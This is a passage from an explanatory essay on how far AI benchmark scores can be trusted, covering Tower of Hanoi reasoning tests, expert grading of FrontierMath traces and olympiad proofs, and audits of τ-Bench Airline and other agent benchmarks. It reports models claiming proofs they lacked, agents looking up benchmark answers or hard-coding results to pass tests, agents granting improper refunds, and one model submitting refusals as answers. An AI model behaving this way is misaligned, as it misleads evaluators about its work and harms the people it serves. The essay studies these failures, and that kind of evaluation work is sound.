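Critics objected that the models already knew such a famous algorithm, so a reminder couldn't help. Apple therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no real improvement. But the algorithm it supplied for Checker Jumping is a search, in which the model tries every legal move and goes back when it gets stuck. The model still has to find the solution, and may have to write much more than the solution itself, so the result is poor evidence that models can't follow prescribed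 steps.

Raju and Netrapalli's cleaner version labelled ten disks at random, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1, whose position from the right gives the disk, counting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models had to write the first c moves, and accuracy still collapsed as c grew, so failure to discover the algorithm can't explain the result.

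Two other groups split the task into short pieces. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, starting from where the previous moves had ended. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without progressing.

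Dellibarda Varela and colleagues seem right to conclude that output length was not the whole problem. But splitting the task doesn't stop errors from adding up, because the model still has to get all 255 moves right. The researchers also made only ten attempts at each size, and ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and no tools. Their system worked like this:

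1. Each call to the model contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model wrote one move and the position that would result.
3. Software discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong.
4. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, it should make about 1,049 errors over the whole puzzle. With voting, and one likely wrong answer competing with the right one, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

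(1 − p)³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

which is about one in a billion for p = 0.999. Over a million moves, this leaves about a 0.1% chance of any error. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they weren't entirely, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. But the run finished without a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, unlike when Claude had to write everything in one response. This difference suggests that the growing text caused some of the extra errors. The result also shows that a model whose score collapses at eight disks may still be able to perform the steps. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini can plan, because people supplied the strategy and software did the bookkeeping.

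### Unsolvable crossings and short puzzles

Lawsen's most serious objection of the three was to River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple's original paper described tests of this kind. A model that recognised this would have scored zero, although Lawsen doesn't show an output of a model doing so. Unsolvable items produce false failures, as broken tasks do in agent benchmarks, and extra sampling would not reveal the fault.

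Apple may have used a larger boat for puzzles with six or more pairs. A reader commenting on Chan's *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* pointed out that a passage in the paper's appendix implied this, and Chan accepted that it was possible. In its revised paper, Apple keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs and argues that its conclusion stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, where the three-pair solution takes just 11 crossings.

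This reply matters because an accumulation of small errors can hardly explain failure on such a short puzzle. A model that was 99% accurate on each crossing would solve it 90% of the time. The model would have to get about 24% of crossings wrong for its success rate to fall to 5%. Apple also reports collapse on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. These short puzzles are better evidence of weak reasoning than the Tower of Hanoi, although they attracted much less attention.

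They aren't evidence of a general barrier, though. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple had used for two and three pairs. It also solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. That puzzle needs only a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is ever separated from their agent. The solution takes nearly 200 crossings, so the model can evidently manage a long list of moves when the pattern is simple. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where the model used the most tokens and failed most often.

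The results support the claim that the models Apple tested almost never wrote a correct list of moves for nine or more disks in a single response without tools. They are too narrow to support Gary Marcus's argument in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, which treated failure with eight disks as a reason to doubt that such systems could ever make great scientific discoveries. The critics' evidence supports the claim that models could produce the algorithm and sometimes declined to write out the moves, but not that they would otherwise have written them correctly.

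Research in 2026 still finds this weakness. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy collapses as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi grow. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and makes it write the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the pieces. Both papers appeared in the spring, before GPT-6 Astra, and Raju and Netrapalli used models from 2025, so these studies don't establish how many disks the best models of late 2026 can handle without tools. With tools, the puzzles no longer test much, because a model can write and run a short program that solves them.

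## Right answers and sound arguments: mathematicians reading FrontierMath traces and olympiad proofs

A program could check every move the models made in the Tower of Hanoi. Ordinary mathematical arguments are much harder to check automatically, so most mathematics benchmarks compare only the final answer with the correct one. Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the argument behind a right answer to find out whether it is sound. In 2025 two teams had experts do this for leading models of the time, one with reasoning traces and the other with finished proofs.

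### Twenty-nine traces

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets a point if the answer is right.

Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 raw traces from o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini set to high effort. OpenAI supplied the traces, and 13 of them led to the right answer.

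The readers agreed that the model could draw on a great deal of mathematics. On about 66% of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results, and it often did so even when a problem's author had disguised the technique needed. One reader called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". It tried quick experiments to explore a problem, reasoned in loose language, and readily calculated and wrote code. Others thought it lacked original ideas. One said that it relied on a few approaches and made no real progress once it had tried them all.

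About 75% of the 29 traces, or about 22, contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas or web addresses that don't exist. Only about seven had none, so at least six of the 13 right answers came from traces with hallucinations. A hallucination in a trace is therefore weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

### Answers without proofs

In one trace, the model made a correct conjecture, didn't try to prove it, and used it to get the right answer. Epoch calls this "cheesing" and reports that it happened in "a substantial minority" of the 13 correct traces. More than half involved none, so at most six involved any.

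Most FrontierMath problems are private, so Epoch cannot print them, but one of the public samples shows how such guessing works. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, an October 2025 report that Google commissioned, describes Deep Think's attempts at a variant of this problem. A solver can either recall a formula from a 2020 paper or derive it. When Deep Think tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and guessing a formula that fitted them. Epoch designed the actual benchmark problems to resist this strategy, but evidently succeeded only in part.

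A guess of this kind shows that the model can find answers to very hard problems, but it is a false pass if the test is meant to show that the model can do the mathematics the problem's author had in mind. (Mathematicians guess from small cases all the time, but they usually then try to prove the guess.) The seven or more traces without cheesing are good evidence that the model can do the intended mathematics on at least some problems.

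### Where the traces came from

OpenAI chose the subset of problems, ran the model with its own scaffold and sent Epoch some of the traces. Epoch didn't have the code or the rest of the traces. It also didn't look closely at whether the traces were faithful.

Thirteen of the 29 traces (45%) had right answers, but the same model scored 11% when Epoch tested it, and OpenAI had reported about 32% with its own set-up. A random draw of 29 attempts would include 13 or more right answers only about four times in a million if the true rate was 11%, and about 10% of the time if it was 32%. The traces therefore probably came from a stronger set-up than Epoch's, from a selection with more successes than usual, or both.

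So the 45% isn't a usable estimate of how often o3-mini-high solves FrontierMath problems. The other percentages have the same weakness. A model with more time to check its work may hallucinate less, or it may write more and hallucinate more often.

### Errors that a small sample misses

Suppose that OpenAI had drawn the 29 traces at random. If a share f of all traces contains a certain error, the chance that it appears at least once among n traces is

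1 − (1 − f)^n

This is the formula for pass@k, with errors in place of successes.

| Share of traces with the error | Chance that it appears among 29 | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 25% | over 99.9% | 11 |

Twenty-nine traces are thus enough to find common habits, such as guessing without proof, but they are weak evidence that an error never occurs. An error that appeared in none of the 29 could still affect up to about 10% of the model's traces, at 95% confidence. If an error matters only when the answer is right, only the 13 correct traces count, and the limit rises to about 21%.

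These figures also assume that the readers notice every error. If they notice an error only half the time, the chance that they catch an error that occurs in 5% of traces at least once in the 29 traces falls from 77% to 52%. Missed errors seem a real risk in long, repetitive traces on advanced mathematics.

The estimates are imprecise even for common faults. If 22 of 29 randomly chosen traces contain hallucinations, the true share among all traces could be between about 58% and 88%.

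### Proofs for the 2025 USA olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) asked models for full proofs on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best high-school students. They began testing within hours of the problems' release and had experts grade the proofs.

The fifth problem shows how much easier an answer can be than a proof. It asks for all positive integers k such that

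(1/(n + 1)) · (C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k)

is an integer for every positive integer n. For n = 2 the expression is (2^k + 2)/3, which is an integer only when k is even. That rules out every odd k in one line. A solver who tries a few even values will find that they keep working, and can write down the correct answer, "all even k", within minutes. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that every even k works for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

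The grading worked like this:

1. Each of 11 models solved each problem four times, which made 264 solutions.
2. The team wrote a marking scheme for each problem. On the first problem, for example, the main transformation was worth three points and the final step one.
3. Two of the four graders, all former members of national olympiad teams or finalists for selection, independently marked each solution out of 7.
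4. They also recorded the first serious error in each solution.

The graders saw only the finished solutions, without the reasoning traces, and for the first models they didn't know which one had written them.

Seven of the 11 models scored under 5%. DeepSeek-R1, which had got 76.7% on AIME 2024 in the tests by Dang and colleagues, got 2.0 points out of 42. The o3-mini model that the mathematicians had read for Epoch, also on high effort, got 0.9, or about 2%. These seven models produced 168 solutions, and just one earned full marks. The other four models did better: o4-mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 19% and 25%, and a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30%. (DeepSeek released that version two months after the contest, so its training data could have included published solutions.)

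Petrov and colleagues sorted the errors into four types: faulty logic, unjustified assumptions, the wrong overall approach (which they call "creativity") and mistakes in calculation. Faulty logic was the most common. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a claim for a single index and then treated it as proved for every index. The models were generally good at calculation, though the original R1 made more slips than the others.

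Students who fail to solve a problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. The graders found only two attempts, both by o3, in which the model admitted it had not solved the problem. In the spring of 2025, then, a model's confidence that it had a proof was very weak evidence that it did.

### How much of the gap comes from bad proofs

The USAMO is much harder than AIME, as well as being graded on proofs, so R1's scores don't show that most of its right answers on AIME had bad arguments behind them. A model that can't solve a problem will fail whether it is graded on answers or proofs. A fair comparison needs both for the same problems.

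*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared final-answer accuracy with proof correctness on 112 recent competition problems. Experts checked the arguments in solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

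So final-answer scores overstated how often models could justify their answers, by an amount that varied a lot between models. But the gap was much smaller than R1's drop from 76.7% to 5% on the USAMO. That drop probably came mostly from harder problems, with sloppy proofs making it somewhat worse.

### Expert graders and cheaper substitutes

Each of the four USAMO graders had to mark 132 solutions to cover 11 models on six problems. Even that was too little data to rank the top four models reliably. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges spent four weeks marking 5,062 proofs simply as correct or incorrect. Most proofs had only one judge. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time if their errors are independent.

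Finer grades are harder to agree on. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct proofs of the 2025 USAMO problems and had two experts give 48 of the resulting proofs a mark out of 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of these proofs and marks within one point of each other to 85%. A one-point disagreement hardly matters when one model scores 2% and another 30%, but it could easily reverse a close ranking.

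Language models are much cheaper graders, but the early ones were dreadful at it. Petrov and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. Average totals out of 42 for some of the models were:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
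| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

When o3-mini graded the proofs, it gave its own nearly 22 times as many points as the human graders had, and the difference between the best and worst models almost vanished. The grades from o4-mini were closer to the human grades for DeepSeek's and Google's models but far too high for OpenAI's.

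A year later this had improved. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics problems, graded the 2026 USAMO with a jury of three language models, took the lowest of their marks and then had people review every solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the jury's totals were within a percentage point of the final human totals for the three models it compared. The agreement is less impressive because the reviewers could read the jury's explanations. On the two geometry problems, where the solutions ran to pages of algebra, they also assumed that the jury had found every issue. Relying on a single judge was still risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, whereas the score after human review was 47.0%.

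### Problems that need a new idea

One of the mathematicians in Epoch's survey suggested that an olympiad problem for 13-year-olds that needed a new idea would be harder for AI than a technical calculation with curves over finite fields. Most of the others also noticed a lack of creativity. This description of o3-mini-high fits its USAMO score well.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that these five were of easy to medium difficulty and could be solved with fairly obvious approaches. The sixth was very hard and required creativity, and neither model found the right answer.

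In the October report, Epoch tried the public version of Deep Think on a problem from the 2024 IMO that needs an unusual idea but very little knowledge. A snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. There is one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and at most one in each column. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the start but remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail gets across. Going straight down each column in turn can take up to 2,023 attempts, but a clever strategy takes at most three.

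Deep Think answered "3" in four out of ten tries, but its reasoning was wrong each time. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and then argued that some third attempt must succeed, without specifying that attempt. This plan fails if two monsters are diagonally next to each other. A benchmark that checked only the answer would have given the model 40%, while a strict proof grader would have given it zero. The problem was public before Deep Think's training data ended, so the model may well have memorised the answer without the argument.

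There was already some evidence against the mathematicians' diagnosis, at least for FrontierMath. The people who wrote its problems had rated how much creativity, background knowledge and precision each one needed. Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge or precision (correlations of −0.22 and −0.24), but the amount of creativity needed made little difference (−0.09). Epoch AI notes that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because someone who has seen a trick before doesn't have to invent it. This suggests that models with more knowledge might solve problems that had seemed to need new ideas.

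Whatever the explanation, the weakness didn't last on olympiad problems. A DeepSeek model with a special scaffold scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates. The official jury graded its proofs, and the score would have put it among the top three human contestants. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. By the 2026 IMO, perfect scores by leading models were old news, and Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that a cheap open-weight model cleared the gold-medal line with 30 points out of 42. (Cline makes software for running such models and organised the test itself, though with blind grading.)

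A perfect olympiad score makes it very unlikely that there is a class of olympiad problems AI can't solve. As a prediction of what AI would be able to solve, the mathematicians' view was wrong within about a year. But a perfect score doesn't show that the models had the ideas a human would need. All nine correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO's geometry problem used brute-force algebra instead of geometric insight, and many models still calculated their way through the geometry problems in 2026.

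Models took a little longer to solve research-level mathematics problems. In June 2026 the First Proof project, run by a team of mathematicians, tested models on ten unpublished ones. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven basically right, while Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) gives the number as six.

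MathArena has retired its olympiad benchmarks and now takes its questions from new research papers. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol got 90.4% of the latest final-answer questions right. It scored 35.8% at proving new results in Lean, where the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 47.2%. A score on final answers therefore can't stand in for a score on proofs. But the gap doesn't mean that half of the right answers rest on bad arguments, because the two sets contain different problems and a model can know a proof but fail to formalise it.

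The bluffing has changed more. MathArena also asks models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August 2026 set claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false and the other 91 admitted that the model couldn't prove it. In the proof corpus of 2025, by contrast, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions admitted failure. Gemini 4 Argon, another recent model, did worse than GPT-6 Astra. It scored 39.8% on the October set, where a model that always declined to answer would get 66.7%. For the best models, though, a claimed proof is now real evidence that a proof exists.

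### Errors in FrontierMath

Epoch's mathematicians read the traces to learn about the model, but the problems needed checking too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share rose after people checked the flags, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revision of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors affected a similar share of the hardest tier, 19 of its 50 research-level problems.

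Expert authors and reviewers had missed these errors, although some were visible in the results. An older changelog, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, describes a public sample problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, so their answers didn't match the official one. When different models give the same "wrong" answer, that is a good reason to reread the question.

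Errors on this scale can make a score greatly understate a model's ability. Suppose a model solved 17 of the 31 sound problems in the hardest tier and got no credit for the 19 faulty ones, for a score of 17 out of 50, or 34%. If its answers to the 12 problems that Epoch later corrected had been right, its score on the revised tier would be 29 out of 43, or 67%.

The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could do. An October 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Only about 58% of the problems were free of errors. Some errors may not have affected the answer, but faulty problems probably explain much of what looked like the limit of the models' ability.

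As models improve, faulty problems make up a larger share of their failures. If 42% of problems are faulty and nobody can get credit for them, a model that solves half of the sound problems will fail 71% of the whole set, and faulty problems will make up 59% of its failures. For a model that solves 90% of the sound problems, they will make up 88%. MathArena encountered this problem when it collected problems that no leading model could solve. At a late stage it had 24, and closer checking showed that half were flawed.

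The same issue may affect the 29 traces. If OpenAI's subset was typical, about 12 of its problems had errors, and some of the 16 "wrong" answers may have been right. In those cases, a mathematician explaining why the model failed would have blamed the model for a mistake in the answer key.

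## Reading the logs of a customer-service benchmark: how τ-Bench Airline scores changed

Faulty answer keys also lowered scores on τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released τ-Bench (pronounced "tau-bench") in June 2024, and AI developers soon used it widely. In May 2026 Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues reported in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that half of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 models nearly doubled. The faults look real, but the increase is weaker evidence of what the models can do than it seems.

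### How the test works

In each task, a language model plays a customer, following written instructions. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a policy document. In one example, the customer wants to change a reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and will ask the agent to cancel and rebook if the change isn't possible. The policy forbids any change to a basic economy ticket, and it forbids cancelling the ticket more than 24 hours after booking. The database shows that the customer booked a basic economy ticket 21 hours earlier. So the agent should refuse the change but may cancel the ticket and book a new one.

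Software then compares the final database with the one that the answer key's actions would produce. In some tasks it also checks the agent's messages for required information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a fuller study of the same models, praises this kind of grading for its "unambiguous success criteria". The comparison is exact, but it gives the wrong grade whenever the answer key is wrong.

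Kirgis and colleagues scored the models by pass^5 (success on all five attempts at a task), which suits customer service because a company needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

### Finding the faults

The 13 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The audit worked like this:

1. The researchers looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks where the more capable agents did relatively badly.
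2. They used these to write instructions for two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the logs of failed runs together with the policy and the answer key.
3. A judge flagged a task if the agent had followed the policy, had reasonably done what the customer asked, and had failed because of a fault in the task.
4. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

Tasks where better agents do worse are worth looking for because they can point to errors in the answer key. If an answer key contradicts the policy, the agents that follow the policy most reliably will fail most often.

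The audit found faults in 25 tasks:

- Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy. Some required the agent to give a customer a certificate (a travel credit) that the policy ruled out.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions. In one, the customer wants to cancel a reservation but the instructions don't specify which.
- Eight had database or grading errors. In one, the passenger's date of birth in the answer key differed from the one in the database. In another, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

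The judges were useful but flagged too many tasks. The researchers confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have meant discarding 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound. Each judge missed only one or two of the confirmed faults, but the true number of misses may be higher, because the researchers already had the judges' flags when they did their own check.

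Better support comes from *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Amazon had already audited the same tasks. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that audit only after finishing their own analysis. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues flagged 20 of the same ones. The two teams agreed on whether to flag 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Their disagreements show how easy it is to miss a fault. For example, Amazon's team flagged task 46 but not task 45, which has the same fault according to Kirgis and colleagues.

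Amazon's list of corrections describes one of the certificate cases. A customer's flight was delayed, but the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent that correctly refused to issue it would fail.

### Why the score doubled

Mean pass^5 rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. It is easy to work out what the models scored on the tasks that were left out:

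(50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6%

If models score almost nothing on half of a test, removing that half roughly doubles their average score. This would happen even if the 25 removed tasks were sound but too hard for the models. The researchers also used low success as one sign of a faulty task, so the doubling can't show that faults caused the failures. The logs and answer keys contain the evidence that they did.

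The choice of pass^5 also makes the effect look bigger. Princeton University, where several of the researchers work, publishes average accuracy for 13 agents on two versions of the benchmark. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 tasks, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 with known faults. The agents averaged about 44% on the full set and 62% on the clean one, so removing the faulty tasks raised average accuracy by about two fifths. The agents therefore passed the faulty tasks about a quarter of the time, which means many of the faults made success a matter of luck instead of ruling it out. An agent with a 25% chance of passing a task has only about a 0.1% chance of passing it five times in a row.

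The result also depends on whether ambiguous tasks count as faulty. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on building data pipelines, keeps ambiguous descriptions because agents should be able to deal with them. This seems reasonable for customer service too, since a good agent would ask which card or reservation the customer means. But the simulated customer may have no answer, and if the grader also accepts only one outcome, the agent has to guess.

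The published averages are enough to calculate roughly what other choices would have done to the score:

| Tasks removed | Tasks left | Mean pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20.8% |
| The 17 with policy conflicts or database and grading errors | 33 | 30% to 32% |
| The 20 that both teams flagged | 30 | 33% to 35% |
| All 25 | 25 | 40.0% |

The score goes up in every case, but "doubled" is the top of the range.

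### Faults that raise the score

The judges in this audit read only failed runs, so they could find false failures but not false passes, and every correction raised the score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own audit of 150 failed runs.

The τ-Bench Airline logs probably contained false passes. *Veritas* (2026) found that an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench. In these tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database, usually because the agent should refuse a request, and the grader doesn't require any particular information in the messages. An agent can therefore pass by explaining the policy and politely refusing, or by getting stuck.

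Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts read successful runs as well as failed ones. On 112 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, they found eight false failures and three false passes. Correcting only the false failures would have raised the score by 7.1 points, but correcting both kinds of error raises it by 4.5.

In one of the false failures, a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grader wanted to see "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. (This is evidently an airline task, although the paper lists it under retail.)

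In one of the false passes, a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent passed the case to a human without returning anything. The experts called this a failure, but in a similar retail task, Cuadron and colleagues deleted the return from the answer key because they thought an agent should not take irreversible steps after handing a case to a human. Experts evidently can't always settle what the right answer is. For *ELT-Bench-Verified*, experts reviewed 30 disputed answers and agreed with each other only 57.8% of the time on average, so the benchmark dropped those answers.

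### Repairing the tasks and running them again

A stronger test than removing faulty tasks is to repair them and run the models again, because the models then face the whole set. Cuadron and colleagues had already done this. They went through every task, corrected the answer keys, added missing detail to the customers' instructions and reran three models. The scores below are average accuracy over three runs:

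| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

The average airline score rose by 21 points, close to the 18-point difference on the Princeton pages. So the models could do much better than their original scores indicated. The increase doesn't confirm the 40.0% figure, which is for pass^5 and other models, but it is much better evidence than the doubling.

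The repairs also moved GPT-5 from last to first on the airline tasks. Its score rose by 34 points, while Qwen3-Thinking's rose by 9.

Some of the improvement may come from easier tasks. By the team's count, 31 of the 50 airline instructions had lacked important detail, and a customer who states exactly what they want is easier to serve. Still, the faults had clearly distorted more than the models' scores. Amazon's paper is mainly about a safeguard that makes the agent ask the customer for confirmation before any change to the database. With GPT-5, this safeguard seemed to add 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but added only 3.1 on the repaired ones. (With the other two models, it added more on the repaired tasks.)

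Sierra has since adopted many of the corrections. In its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, it credits outside audits, especially Amazon's, and says some fixes came from Anthropic. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Sierra notes that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of attempts on the airline tasks. Better models and better tasks both contributed to that rise, but the pass rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

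τ-Bench Airline may be an unusually bad case. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026 and reran several agents. Most improved, but the largest gain was 12.1%.

### Customers who press for exceptions

Logs also show how an agent fails, which matters when two agents have the same score. Kirgis and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids. They then used an LLM judge to look for conversations in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

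An improper refund changes the database, so the grader would normally have failed these runs already, and the logs didn't reveal extra failures by GPT-4 Turbo. They showed that more of its failures than Gemini 2.5 Flash's were of a kind that costs the company money. Gemini presumably failed more often in other ways, perhaps by not completing legitimate requests.

I would treat the fourfold difference with some caution. Each model had only 65 conversations, five for each of 13 tasks, and runs on the same task tend to have similar results. An agent can also resist persuasion without being useful, since one that never changes the database never grants an improper refund. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they write that some models would "likely degrade catastrophically" with adversarial users, because the simulated customers are language models following a script, and real customers may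 be more or less persuasive. The finding is good evidence that pass^5 can hide a difference worth testing, but a company would need to test it on its own customers' requests.

### False passes in other benchmarks

The same research group had earlier looked for problems like these on a much larger scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, including τ-Bench Airline, at a cost of about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of calls to the models. One person would need about 3,900 hours, or about two working years, to read them all at the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts, who took about 10.8 minutes per task. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

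Researchers found eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Agents on two other benchmarks wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, some agents charged the wrong credit card.

One fault was in τ-Bench's official repository, which included a scaffold that gave the agent example conversations to imitate. Some of these examples came from the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs. According to the project's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, they removed the affected results in December 2025.

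Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, and an agent can copy the human programmers' fix if the test environment includes the project's later history. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, states that agents could cheat on the official versions of all four agent benchmarks Poolside used, either by reading leaked history or by searching the web for solutions. Poolside removed the leaked history before testing its own models and found no significant cheating in their runs. To know whether a leak inflated a particular score, someone has to check whether the agent used it.

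Deciding whether an agent cheated can be difficult even with the log. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) defines an "integrity gap" as the share of passes that agents didn't earn. It counts an unearned pass as cheating only if the log shows a way around the test, a knowing choice to use it (not required if the act is deceptive in itself), and an effect or intended effect on the grade. By this standard, an agent that comes across the answer in a file by chance hasn't cheated, but its pass still isn't evidence of skill.

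### False failures, and passes that are not good enough

Errors can also understate performance by just as much. METR found a scoring bug in HCAST, its own set of mostly software tasks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the bug had led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues also report that overly strict grading lowered Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score by 17%, which suggests that much of the model's rise from 42% to 95% came from changing the scaffold.

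A refusal can also look like a lack of ability, because a grader that checks only for the right answer would record it as an ordinary failure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 6,390 logs by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one model had submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks.

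In some cases the grade is correct but people read too much into it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study from March 2026 which found that project maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. Many of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, readability or the project's own standards. Most of the rejected solutions still show that an agent can fix the bug, but they don't show that it can replace a programmer. Reading the finished code would reveal these problems, and the agent's reasoning would add little.

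### Would better benchmarks be enough?

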